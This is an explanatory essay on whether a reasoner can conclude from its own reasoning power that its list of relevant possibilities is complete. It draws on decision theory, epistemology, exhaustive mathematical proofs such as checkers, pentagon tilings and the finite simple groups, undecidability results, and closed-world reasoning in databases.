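# Can a reasoner conclude from its own reasoning power that it has considered every relevant possibility?

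## The inference from reasoning power to a complete list

A completeness inference is the step from "I am able enough, and I found nothing more" to "my list of relevant possibilities is complete". People make this inference when they repair machines, diagnose patients, weigh evidence in court or defend a scientific theory, and they seldom notice doing so. Philosophers, logicians, decision theorists, statisticians and psychologists have all studied parts of it, mostly under other names. Whether the inference is sound depends on how the reasoner's abilities compare with what the problem requires, and reasoners often know much more about their abilities than about those requirements.

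Take a mechanic whose customer's car will not start. She has twenty years in the trade. She thinks for a while and writes down five causes: a flat battery, corroded terminals, a dead starter motor, an empty tank, a failed fuel pump. Nothing else comes to mind, so she concludes that the fault must be one of the five and starts testing. (Psychologists have used this same breakdown in experiments on how well people notice gaps in such lists.) Written out, her reasoning runs:

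1. My reasoning capacity is C.
2. I searched for relevant possibilities with capacity C and found the list L, and nothing else.
3. A search with capacity C would have found any further relevant possibility, if there were one.
4. So L is complete.

The argument is valid, so if premises 2 and 3 are true, nothing is missing. "Reasoning capacity" covers the computation, memory, concepts and methods that a reasoner can bring to a problem, relative to what the problem requires. The mechanic has decent evidence for premise 1, since she has repaired thousands of cars. Premise 2 is fairly safe too, although a tired mechanic at the end of a shift may have searched with much less than C.

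The inference depends almost entirely on premise 3, which is about possibilities the mechanic has not thought of. No amount of evidence about her talent can settle it unless she also knows something about the problem. A chess grandmaster can be very good at searching and still have no idea what stops a car from starting. A weaker version of the premise is that the search would *probably* have found any further possibility, and the chance of this is the search's detection probability. This version supports only a weaker conclusion, and the mechanic still needs a reason to think that the chance is high for this car.

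### What has to be on the list

A possibility is a way things might be, described in as much detail as the purpose requires. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) calls such a description a "state" of the world and requires it to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. The sixth egg is good or rotten, which makes two states. Perhaps the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. In that case, Savage says there are four states, and the cook should reason with all four. The cook can turn any doubt into further states this way, but only if the doubt occurs to the cook.

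A *relevant* possibility is one that would change the answer or the decision if the reasoner took it into account. Relevance can be indirect, as in an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*. A conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and she lists two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. She doesn't care about droughts themselves, but if a drought would alter the odds that the moth eats the cactus, the possibility of one can change her decision. She has also overlooked the more directly relevant possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson took the story from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did wipe out the cactus, though some other imported pest controls ended badly. A decision made from an incomplete list can turn out well, so a good outcome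 is weak evidence that the list was complete.

*Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from being unsure whether it holds. The mechanic is unsure about the fuel pump, but she has no opinion, not even an undecided one, about a cause she has never considered. In *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, Elliott (2018) gives the example of a man from an isolated tribe who has never heard of kangaroos. It would be odd to call him agnostic about how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives, since people suspend judgement on questions they have in mind. Elliott reserves the word "unawareness" for people who lack the concepts to frame the thought. Steele and Stefánsson apply it to anything a person could not factor into a decision at the time without more evidence or reflection, so they include absent-mindedness. The wider use suits the completeness inference better,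 because the mechanic's list is incomplete whether the missing cause slipped her mind or was one she could never have imagined.

The *catch-all hypothesis* is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list exhaustive. If the mechanic writes "or something else" under her five causes, she can be logically certain that the truth is on her list. That certainty is of little use, because she can't test "something else" or order a spare part for it. When she draws the completeness inference, she is claiming that the catch-all is false, so adding it to her list withdraws that conclusion without replacing it.

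### Possibilities that a reasoner may ignore

Nobody lists every possibility. The mechanic rightly leaves out the chance that a neighbour swapped the engine for a replica overnight. *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) gives the best-known account of when leaving out a possibility is legitimate. On this account, a person knows something when the evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for those "that we are properly ignoring". A person may not properly ignore a possibility that is actually the case, one that they believe or ought to believe to a sufficient degree (a low degree is enough when error would be disastrous), or one that saliently resembles either of these. Jurors may therefore ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer.

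Holliday (2012) describes a case closer to the garage example in *Knowing What Follows*. Two medical students examine the same patient and both correctly diagnose a common condition. A second common condition produces the same visible symptoms, and only one of the students ran the laboratory tests to rule it out. The professor passes that student and fails the other, who was just lucky. Neither student ruled out an extremely rare disease that the laboratory tests would also have missed, but the professor doesn't hold this against them because no one had any special reason to suspect it.

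Lewis's rules don't license the completeness inference. The list need only contain the possibilities one may not ignore, but even an able reasoner can miss one of those. The actual state of affairs is never properly ignored, so if the customer's car has a sixth fault, the mechanic was wrong to ignore it, however hard she had thought, and she may have had no way of telling. Lewis says explicitly that the rule concerns success in knowing, "not how well he tried". Another rule lets people presuppose that perception, memory and testimony are working until something suggests otherwise. The mechanic could add her own search for causes to those trusted processes only if the search is in fact fairly reliable for problems of this kind, which is what premise 3 asserts.

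### Three ways to miss a possibility

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, observe that "aware" covers a loose cluster of notions and distinguish three: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. Elliott adds a fourth, having taken a possibility into account at some time. A reasoner can be unaware of a possibility in any of these senses, and premise 3 has to rule out every kind of unawareness.

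The most familiar reason for missing a possibility is inattention. Fritz and Lederman's example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did nothing in the night. Inspector Gregory knows what it is for a dog to do nothing, and he grasps the point as soon as Holmes mentions it, but he wasn't attending to it. Similarly, the mechanic in the garage may not consider that the car is an automatic left in "drive", which keeps the starter from turning, even though she has seen this fifty times.

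Unfinished reasoning is harder to spot. Suppose the mechanic knows that the horn and the fuel pump share a fuse in this model, and the customer has told her that the horn died yesterday. It follows that a blown fuse may have cut off the pump, but she has not, in Holliday's phrase, put "two and two together". Logicians call this failure to draw all the consequences of what one already believes logical non-omniscience, and it affects everyone. Savage remarks that people could in principle find out whatever they don't know about the decimal expansion of pi by thinking hard enough. Fritz and Lederman point out that Gregory could not follow a long enough logical truth, even one built only from "and", "not" and the sentence about the dog.

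The remaining way to miss a possibility is to lack a concept needed to think of it. Suppose a mechanic who retired in 1960 is trying to work out why a modern car won't start, and the cause is that the key lacks the right electronic chip. He could go over the battery, spark and fuel all afternoon without considering the chip, because he has no concept of a key that contains one.

More computation helps with inattention and unfinished reasoning. A machine that runs through every part in the service manual will reach the gear selector. If the mechanic knows 200 facts about the car and its history, they form 19,900 pairs, far too many for her to try in a morning. A computer can go through them almost at once and arrive at the fuse. Elliott says, crudely, that the "bigger and better" a person's brain, the more that person will attend to and derive among the things he or she can entertain at all.

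Computation may stop helping with that last condition, and a small model shows why. Suppose only two things matter about a car: whether the battery is flat and whether the key carries the right chip. There are then four possible states and sixteen sets of states, and each set is a proposition that someone might believe. The retired mechanic, who has no notion of a chip in a key, can express only four of the sixteen: that the battery is flat, that it isn't, that it is one or the other, and that it is both. However long he combines these with "and", "or" and "not", he will only get the same four, even with unlimited memory and perfect logic. Elliott uses a model of this shape and concludes that no amount of reasoning with the distinctions a person has will reveal the one that is missing.

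The boundary between unfinished reasoning and a missing concept is less clear than in the model. The mechanic of 1960 knew about locks and radio, so by patiently searching through combinations of what he knew, he might have arrived at a lock that opens to a radio signal from the key. In that case his trouble was unfinished reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson draw the same contrast among historical cases. They count a global "greenhouse effect" as a new combination of concepts before the twentieth century, and the electron as an entirely new concept before the late nineteenth. An observer may struggle to tell which kind of gap a reasoner has, and the reasoner can't tell by how it feels, since in each case nothing more comes to mind. Speed and memory support premise 3 only for possibilities within reach of the concepts the reasoner already has or can build. To find other possibilities, the mechanic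 would do better to read the manual or ask a colleague.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage saw that a theory which starts from a list of states needs some account of where the list comes from, and admitted he had none. *Foundations of Statistics* contrasts two proverbs. Following "Look before you leap" means surveying every possible state and every available plan before acting, while following "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving some of this for later. Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing one policy, in full detail, for the rest of one's life, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous" because it is so far beyond human powers. Planning a picnic or playing chess on the same principle is beyond them too. In practice, people confine their attention to a *small world*, a simplified problem in which they can look before they leap.

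Savage constructs a small world from a larger one by "neglecting some distinctions between states", without removing any state. Suppose the larger world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, and the smaller world is the one brown egg among them. "The brown egg is rotten" then describes the small world completely, but it covers 2,048 states of the large one. Likewise, "the battery is flat" and "the battery is not flat" together cover every state of the car, whether or not a chip is involved, so the retired mechanic's list is logically exhaustive but still lacks the distinction he needs.

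Savage illustrates the same problem with a purchase. Jones is choosing between a sedan for a thousand dollars, a convertible at the same price, and keeping the money. The simplest analysis treats each option as a certain enjoyment. But the convertible is worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and Jones would regret buying either car if illness in the family caused a financial emergency. Savage could formulate no criteria for selecting small worlds, and so for telling which simplifications are safe. He suspected that the choice rests on judgement and experience.

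The economist Ken Binmore has made more of this admission than anyone. The paper *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where a decision-maker can always consider the consequences before acting, and a large world as one where some problems can't be dealt with until they arise. Binmore's book *Rational Decisions* (2008) argues that Savage's theory is therefore the wrong tool for scientific discovery and for macroeconomics. Binmore explains the reasoning most clearly in a later article, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). As Binmore reads Savage, the theory applies only after long preparation that the axioms leave out. The decision-maker goes through every item of information that might ever arrive, asks what she would believe in each case, and revises her snap judgements until they are all consistent. She can finish this in a small world, but in science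 she can't even begin, because nobody can guess what future scientists will regard as the possible states. Binmore denies that more computing power would solve the problem. He gives the example of Newton, whom no one would blame for failing to explore the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

I think is wrong here.

*[Correction: the line "I think is wrong here." is a stray fragment and should be deleted. The section continues below.]*

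Savage and Binmore do not quite agree about what makes a world large. Savage thinks chess is already too big for anyone to consider every possibility before acting, while Binmore says in a footnote that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". Both have a point. The rules of chess fix every position that can arise, so nothing relevant to the game lies outside them, but no player can work through all the positions. A chess player's oversights come from inattention and unfinished reasoning, so a stronger player or a faster machine will make fewer of them. Newton, by contrast, missed possibilities that lay outside the framework in which he was calculating. A doctoral thesis, *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, uses the term "state space uncertainty" for cases where a person's list of states is not exhaustive and unforeseen contingencies can occur.

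Premise 3 of the mechanic's argument is therefore easiest to defend when her problem resembles chess, with a fixed set of parts that each fail in known ways. An old car with a full workshop manual comes close to that, but a car that a previous owner rewired at home does not, even though she brings the same twenty years of experience to both.

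## Problems in which a search can be proved exhaustive

For some problems, the reasoner can prove premise 3 of the mechanic's argument, that her search would have turned up any further possibility. Her talent then no longer matters, because a slower searcher who followed the same steps would end with the same list. Such proofs are easy for small games. Mathematicians have also found them for a few problems with infinitely many possibilities, though for one of these an able mathematician mistakenly announced success almost fifty years before it was achieved.

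### Games with finitely many positions

In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing. That allows at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which can't arise in play. A patient person could write out the rest and mark whether best play from each leads to a win for crosses, a win for noughts or a draw. The list would be complete because the rules determine every possible position, as they do in chess.

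Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, completing a project begun in 1989. They worked partly backward from the end of the game. A computer listed every position with one piece on the board, where the winner is obvious, then every position with two pieces, and so on, working out the value of each from the positions its legal moves lead to. By 2005 this database covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. A second search ran forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the database.

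The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, or one for every five million positions in the game. To show that Black can't force a win, the program has to consider every move open to Black, but for each of them it needs only one White reply that holds the draw. White's other replies make no difference to the proof, so the positions the program skipped were provably irrelevant. There are about 300 ways to play the first three moves, many of them duplicates, and the proof needed only 19.

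None of this relied on playing strength. By 1996 the group's program Chinook was much stronger than any human, and grandmasters had thought for decades that perfect play leads to a draw. They were right, but strong play could not prove it, because an unbeaten player may not have met an opponent who knows the refutation. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and even he sometimes overlooked a losing move. People had also confused strength with exhaustiveness before. In 1963 an early program won a single game against a capable player, and over the years people came to claim that checkers was "solved".

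An exhaustive proof still leaves some doubt about premise 2, that the search took place as described. Programs have bugs, and data can get corrupted in transmission. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results, ran consistency checks and pointed to independent confirmation of some of the computations. This is ordinary evidence about whether a machine worked correctly, and it's much easier to get than evidence about possibilities nobody has thought of.

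Chess is far bigger, with somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, but the same backward method works on its endings. By 2018 chess programmers had complete tables for every ending with seven or fewer pieces, including kings. These tables cover more than 400 trillion positions and are correct even when a grandmaster disagrees with them.

### The convex pentagons that tile the plane

A shape *tiles the plane* if copies of it can cover a flat surface without gaps or overlaps. All triangles and quadrilaterals do. Regular pentagons don't, but some irregular ones do, such as the outline of a house with a floor, two walls and a pitched roof. The problem is to find every *convex* pentagon (one whose corners all point outwards) that tiles the plane. Angles and side lengths vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates and nobody can check them one at a time.

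A proof can dispose of infinitely many shapes at once, however. Kershner, in *On Paving the Plane*, gives a short argument that no convex polygon with seven or more sides can tile. Let *n* be the number of sides, and let *k* be the average number of edges that meet at a point where corners come together. Counting points, edges and tiles over a very large area gives

2(*n* + *k*) = *kn*, and so *k* = 2*n*/(*n* − 2).

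At least three edges meet at every such point when the tiles are convex, so *k* can't be less than 3. A seven-sided tile would need *k* = 14/5, which is too small, and tiles with more sides would need an even smaller *k*. The argument covers every convex heptagon, including those nobody has imagined.

Pentagons pass this test, so mathematicians had to sort them another way. In his 1918 doctoral thesis, Karl Reinhardt identified five types, each defined by conditions on the angles and sides. The house belongs to the first type, in which three neighbouring angles add up to 360 degrees. Reinhardt didn't claim that the list was complete. He thought the same approach could finish the job, but that the work would be very tedious and might yield nothing new. According to Kershner, everyone in the field thought the list was probably complete.

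Richard Kershner, of Johns Hopkins University, returned to the problem every five or ten years for about 35 years, until he found a way of classifying the cases that he considered "humanly possible to carry to completion (though just barely)". In 1968 he announced three new types and a theorem that a convex pentagon tiles the plane if and only if it belongs to one of the eight types then known. Finding three types that everyone else had missed for fifty years showed his ability. He left out the proof that the list was complete because it would fill a large book.

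Readers trusted Kershner's claim. When an article in *The Mathematical Gazette* ended by asking whether there were other possibilities, a reader replied in a letter, *Tessellations with Pentagons*, that Kershner had proved theorems that answered the question.

But Kershner was wrong. In 1975 Martin Gardner described the eight types in a *Scientific American* column, and a computer scientist named Richard James soon found a ninth. Marjorie Rice, a San Diego homemaker who had taken only one year of mathematics in high school, found four more. Rolf Stein added a fourteenth in 1985.

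Zong, in *Can You Pave the Plane with Identical Tiles?*, attributes part of the failure to Kershner's unstated assumption that neighbouring tiles always share a whole edge. In James's tiling, some tiles are offset like bricks in a wall. But one of Rice's types tiles with whole edges matching, so Kershner must also have missed a case that his assumption allowed. His paper gave no hint of his method, so readers had little chance of catching either mistake except by finding another pentagon that tiles.

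In 2015 Casey Mann, Jennifer McLoud-Mann and David Von Derau found the fifteenth type with a computer search that was exhaustive within a limit. They considered tilings made by repeating a block of tiles, and went through the possible blocks in order of size. They found the new type at blocks of three and showed that there were no other new types up to blocks of four. They suspected that blocks couldn't get much larger than four tiles but had no proof, so there could still have been a sixteenth type at blocks of five.

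Rao (2017), in *Exhaustive search of convex pentagons which tile the plane*, proved that the fifteen known families of convex pentagons that tile the plane are the only ones. The first stage of the proof shows that a pentagon's corners can meet in only a limited number of ways. Wherever corners meet in a tiling, their angles add up to 360 degrees, or to 180 degrees if the meeting point lies partway along another tile's side. Every tile has one of each corner, so over the whole plane the five corners must occur equally often. If one corner outnumbers another at one kind of meeting point, the second must therefore outnumber the first at some other kind. More generally, if the five corners are given any weights that add up to zero, and the weights total more than zero at one kind of meeting point, they must total less than zero at another.

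That reasoning would fail if the first kind of meeting point were vanishingly rare, since a few stray points don't need balancing. Rao first shows that if ever larger patches of a tiling lack some kind of meeting point, the same pentagon can tile the whole plane without that kind. The proof therefore only needs to cover tilings in which no kind is vanishingly rare.

Rao's program then builds up sets of meeting points that satisfy these conditions, adding one kind at a time. Each addition adds another equation for the angles, so the search goes at most five levels deep, and Rao proves that each level has finitely many choices. The program took about 40 seconds and ended with 371 cases. The number of cases was not guaranteed in advance to be finite, as the mathematician Greg Kuperberg explained in Quanta Magazine's *Pentagon Tiling Proof Solves Century-Old Math Problem* (2017).

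In the second stage, the program took each of the 371 cases and tried to lay down tiles one by one. When the side lengths didn't determine whether two corners fell in the same place or one lay to the left or right of the other, the program tried all three possibilities. Every branch ended either in a contradiction or in one of 24 types. Fifteen of these were the known types, four were special cases of known types, and five were degenerate, meaning that no actual pentagon fits them.

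Kershner and Rao each produced a list and claimed it was complete. To believe Kershner, a reader had to trust that his classification covered every case and that he had made no mistakes in a book's worth of calculation. Rao proved that every case was covered, using facts about angles that hold for any convex pentagon, and did the calculation with a program whose work others could repeat. Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, independently reproduced the most important half of the calculation. Rao's proof doesn't require him to be better than Kershner or Rice at thinking of pentagons, and he found no new types.

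### The finite simple groups

A *group* is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, which don't break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit none of these families.

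Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found a sixth until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965. Others followed quickly, including the largest, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements and which Robert Griess constructed in 1980. A group theorist in 1950 could have argued that the list was complete because able people had found no others in more than seventy years, but 21 sporadic groups were still undiscovered.

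Finding examples and proving that there are no others are separate tasks. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs many of the groups on the list but explicitly does not prove that the list is complete. (Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.) The company Axiom Math makes the same distinction in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). However many examples mathematicians find, there might be more, so a classification has to show why every possible finite simple group must be on the list.

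In outline, if some simple group were missing from the list, there would be a smallest missing one. Any simple group that appears as a building block inside it would be smaller, and so already on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has an even number of elements unless it is cyclic, so the missing group would contain an *involution*, an element that does nothing when applied twice, like a half-turn. The elements that commute with the involution form a smaller group, called its centralizer, whose building blocks must all be on the list. Group theorists went through the possible centralizers and showed that any simple group with one of them is a known group, so the missing group can't exist.

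The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Samoilova (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, gives the usual dates. Daniel Gorenstein completed the classification in 1983, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished the proof in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. In between, mathematicians used the theorem freely, although one large class of cases, the "quasithin" groups, had no complete published proof. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the episode to study the part that trust and consensus play in mathematics.

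On October 26, 2026, Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and conditions an author had forgotten to state, but 34 were more serious.

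The largest error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. The theorem classifies groups in which, for some involution, the largest normal subgroup of odd order in its centralizer isn't contained in the largest normal subgroup of odd order in the whole group. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

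*FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project to formalize the same literature, describes a mistake in a standard textbook's list of the subgroups of certain simple groups. With the conditions as printed, the list omits a 20-element subgroup of a group with 7,800 elements. Many specialists had used the list, and this omission was much easier to overlook than a missing sporadic group would have been.

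None of these corrections added a simple group to the classification. Group theorists had the right list decades before they had a fully sound proof of it, while Kershner had neither. At the time, the two announcements would have looked similar to an outsider, since both came from people with excellent records who reported that an extremely long argument had worked. But most of the group theorists' argument was in print, in pieces that other specialists used and sometimes repaired, while Kershner hadn't written the book that was to contain his. That was a reason to trust the group theorists more, though it fell well short of proving them right.

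### Lists that no algorithm can declare finished

Rao's search ended because he ran out of cases to check, but for some families of problems no general method can determine whether the cases will run out. In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of mathematical problems, the tenth of which asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such procedure exists.

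A computer can, in principle, list an equation's integer solutions by trying all combinations of integers between −1 and 1, then between −2 and 2, and so on. Any solution will turn up eventually, but the computer can't in general tell when it has found them all. Suppose an algorithm could take any equation, with any list of its solutions, and correctly report whether the list was complete. Given an equation and an empty list, it would report "complete" if the equation had no solutions and "incomplete" if it had some. Hilbert wanted an algorithm that could tell these two cases apart, and none exists, so no algorithm can check every list for completeness.

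One example is the equation *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 33. Mathematicians searched for integer solutions for decades, with better and better computers, and found none. In 2019 Andrew Booker found one in which each of the three numbers has sixteen digits. Until then, the search results were the same as they would have been if the equation had no solutions.

Matiyasevich's theorem rules out a single method that works for every equation. Faster machines don't help, because the theorem covers every algorithm, however much time and memory it uses. But a mathematician can often prove that her list of solutions to a particular equation is complete. For example, 2*x* + 4*y* = 7 has no whole-number solutions, because the left side is always even and 7 is odd.

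Tilings have the same limit, which makes the success with pentagons look luckier. *An aperiodic monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that Hao Wang proposed in 1961 for deciding whether a set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane if touching edges must match in colour. A computer lists all the legal blocks of size 1 × 1, then 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and so on. If the tiles can't cover the plane, some size will have no legal block, and the computer can stop and answer no. If they can cover it in a repeating pattern, the repeating unit will eventually appear inside a block, and the computer can stop and answer yes.

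Wang conjectured that any set of tiles that covers the plane can do so in a repeating pattern, in which case the procedure would always stop. Robert Berger then proved that no algorithm can decide the question for every set of tiles, so some sets must cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. With those sets, the computer lists larger and larger blocks forever, and its results never rule out an answer at the next block size. Rao's result implies that no single convex polygon behaves like this. Smith and colleagues found a single non-convex tile that does, the "hat".

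### Worlds that contain other reasoners

A different obstacle arises when the things a reasoner has to list include other reasoners like herself. Suppose she learns in the standard Bayesian way. She starts with a probability for each hypothesis on her list and raises or lowers it in proportion to how well the hypothesis predicted what she saw. A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If the truth isn't on her list at the start, no amount of evidence will put it there.

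In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied what happens when people who learn like this play a game against each other many times. Each player has beliefs about how the others will play and chooses the best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, the players learn to predict one another, and their play approaches an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing strategy. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, so each player's list of possibilities must include those strategies.

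This requirement is hard to meet, even though it looks very mild. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and Ann considers every strategy that a computer could carry out in one second per move. To choose a move, she has to weigh all of those strategies against Ben's past moves, which takes her much longer than a second. If Ben reasons the same way, his strategy also takes longer than a second, so it isn't on Ann's list. If she allows an hour per move, weighing the longer list takes both of them more than an hour, so the list still leaves out Ben's strategy. If she allows every strategy that any computer could carry out in any amount of time, no computer can do the weighing, and Ben's strategy is again missing from her list.

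Ann has this trouble even though she and Ben are equally clever, and it would remain if both got faster computers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls finding beliefs that avoid this trouble the grain of truth problem, and notes many impossibility results about it.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They use an imaginary device, which *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced to let programs predict other programs that have access to the same device. Such prediction normally leads to paradox, because a program could look up the prediction of its own output and return 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 if the prediction is 0, which would make any definite prediction false.

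A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Given a program and a probability *p*, it reports whether the program returns 1 with a probability above or below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with whatever odds keep everything consistent. Suppose *p* is one half and the program is the contrary one, which does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

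Suppose Ann considers every strategy that a machine with such an oracle could carry out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a machine of the same kind can carry out the best response to suitable beliefs about all these strategies. If Ben also has an oracle and reasons as Ann does, each one's strategy is on the other's list. So a reasoner can in principle have a complete list in a world that contains her equals.

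An ordinary computer can't run a reflective oracle exactly. It can only produce guesses that approach the right answers in the long run, and it generally can't tell how close they are. The list is also complete only for opponents who have the same kind of oracle or something weaker. An opponent with a more powerful device could follow a strategy to which Ann has given zero probability, and her own calculations might not reveal this.

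### The problem as described and the problem as it is

All these proofs apply to a problem as somebody has described it, and they leave open whether the description fits what the reasoner cares about. The same question arose with Savage's small worlds.

The difficulty arises even in mathematics. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the fundamental rules of logic. But somebody first has to write the theorem in a formal language, and a valid formal statement can fail to express the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

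In that example, people would notice the mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says that, as of November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author thinks the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof goes through. This is good evidence against an omission, since a definition that left out a real simple group would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker evidence against a definition that includes too much, because a list with extra entries can still contain every simple group.

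Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no algorithm can reliably check translations of mathematical prose in general into formal language. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in the original, and they show that this is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. Mathematicians can still examine a particular translation and agree that it is right, but they do so by understanding what the author meant, and no search through the formal version can replace that understanding.

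Games have the same gap, although their rules are explicit. The proof that checkers is a draw concerns play from the standard starting position, but tournament players find that position dull and choose the first three moves at random. One of the 19 openings that Schaeffer and colleagues solved for their proof is a forced loss for Black, so the result for the standard position does not hold for every opening a player might be given. Some earlier chess endgame tables ignored the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. They counted as won some endings in which the winner needs more than 500 moves to make the first capture. The programmers had examined every position with those pieces, but under tournament rules the defender could have claimed a draw long before that capture.

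## What a failed search for further possibilities shows

The mechanic has five causes on her list, and she looked for a sixth and found none. She has no proof that her search was exhaustive, but its failure is evidence that the list is complete. This evidence can be anything from worthless to almost conclusive, depending on how likely she was to find a sixth cause if there was one.

### Concluding from one's own ignorance

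A man with no older brother can usually say so at once. In the early 1980s Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International, used his own case to show how odd the grounds for this answer are. He believed that if he had an older brother he would know about it, and he knew of none, so he concluded that he had none. His parents had never told him that he had no older brother, and he hadn't inferred it from other evidence. Moore called this kind of inference *autoepistemic reasoning*, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or belief.

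Moore contrasted the autoepistemic argument with guessing from a rule of thumb. If most MIT graduates were eldest sons, then Moore, as an MIT graduate, could guess that he was one. If he then discovered an older brother, he could keep the rule and count himself an exception. The autoepistemic argument allows no exceptions, so the same discovery would force him to give up the belief that he would have known about an older brother. Likewise, if a colleague names a sixth cause, the mechanic has to give up premise 3 of her argument, that her search would have found any further relevant possibility.

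Moore's premise that he would know if he had an older brother is a good one because a brother would have turned up at meals, in photographs and in family stories. Moore would have heard of him without having to search or be clever. The premise is much weaker for a brother who left no such traces, such as one whom the parents gave up for adoption years earlier and never mentioned.

Databases often rely on a similar premise. An airline's database lists only the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk will conclude that flight 103 doesn't fly that route. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) called this premise the *closed-world assumption*. It treats whatever the database doesn't imply as false. He gives the example of a school with four teachers and three students, where the records show four teacher-student pairs. A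 program that uses only the records can't list any teacher who doesn't teach student B, because the records state only who teaches whom. Under the closed-world assumption, the program lists the two teachers who aren't recorded as teaching B.

Reiter says that the assumption presumes "total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge of its own flights because it decides what they are. Without such knowledge, the assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a repair program knows only that either the battery or the starter is at fault. It can't prove that the battery is at fault, so it concludes that the battery is fine. It concludes the same about the starter, and the two conclusions together contradict what it knew. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database where no entry contains alternative conclusions.

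The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes a related device, *Clark's completion*, under the heading *Complete Knowledge Assumption*. Suppose a program has five rules such as "if the battery is flat, the car won't start", one for each cause on the mechanic's list. The completion adds that the car fails to start *only* if one of the five conditions holds. This denies the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed causes is the true one. The five rules don't support this addition, because they would all still be true if there were fifty more causes.

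Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, calls it "extremely hazardous" to assume the answer is no whenever one can't derive a yes. Suppose a household robot's owner asks whether anyone phoned. The robot may have no record of a call because it was out of earshot when the phone rang. Schubert would have it reason from stated beliefs about how it learns things: it was conscious and within earshot the whole time, it hears phones that ring under those conditions, and it remembers such sounds for several days. Since it remembers no call, it concludes that there was none. Any of these beliefs could be wrong, but if it turns out that someone did call, the robot knows which ones to suspect.

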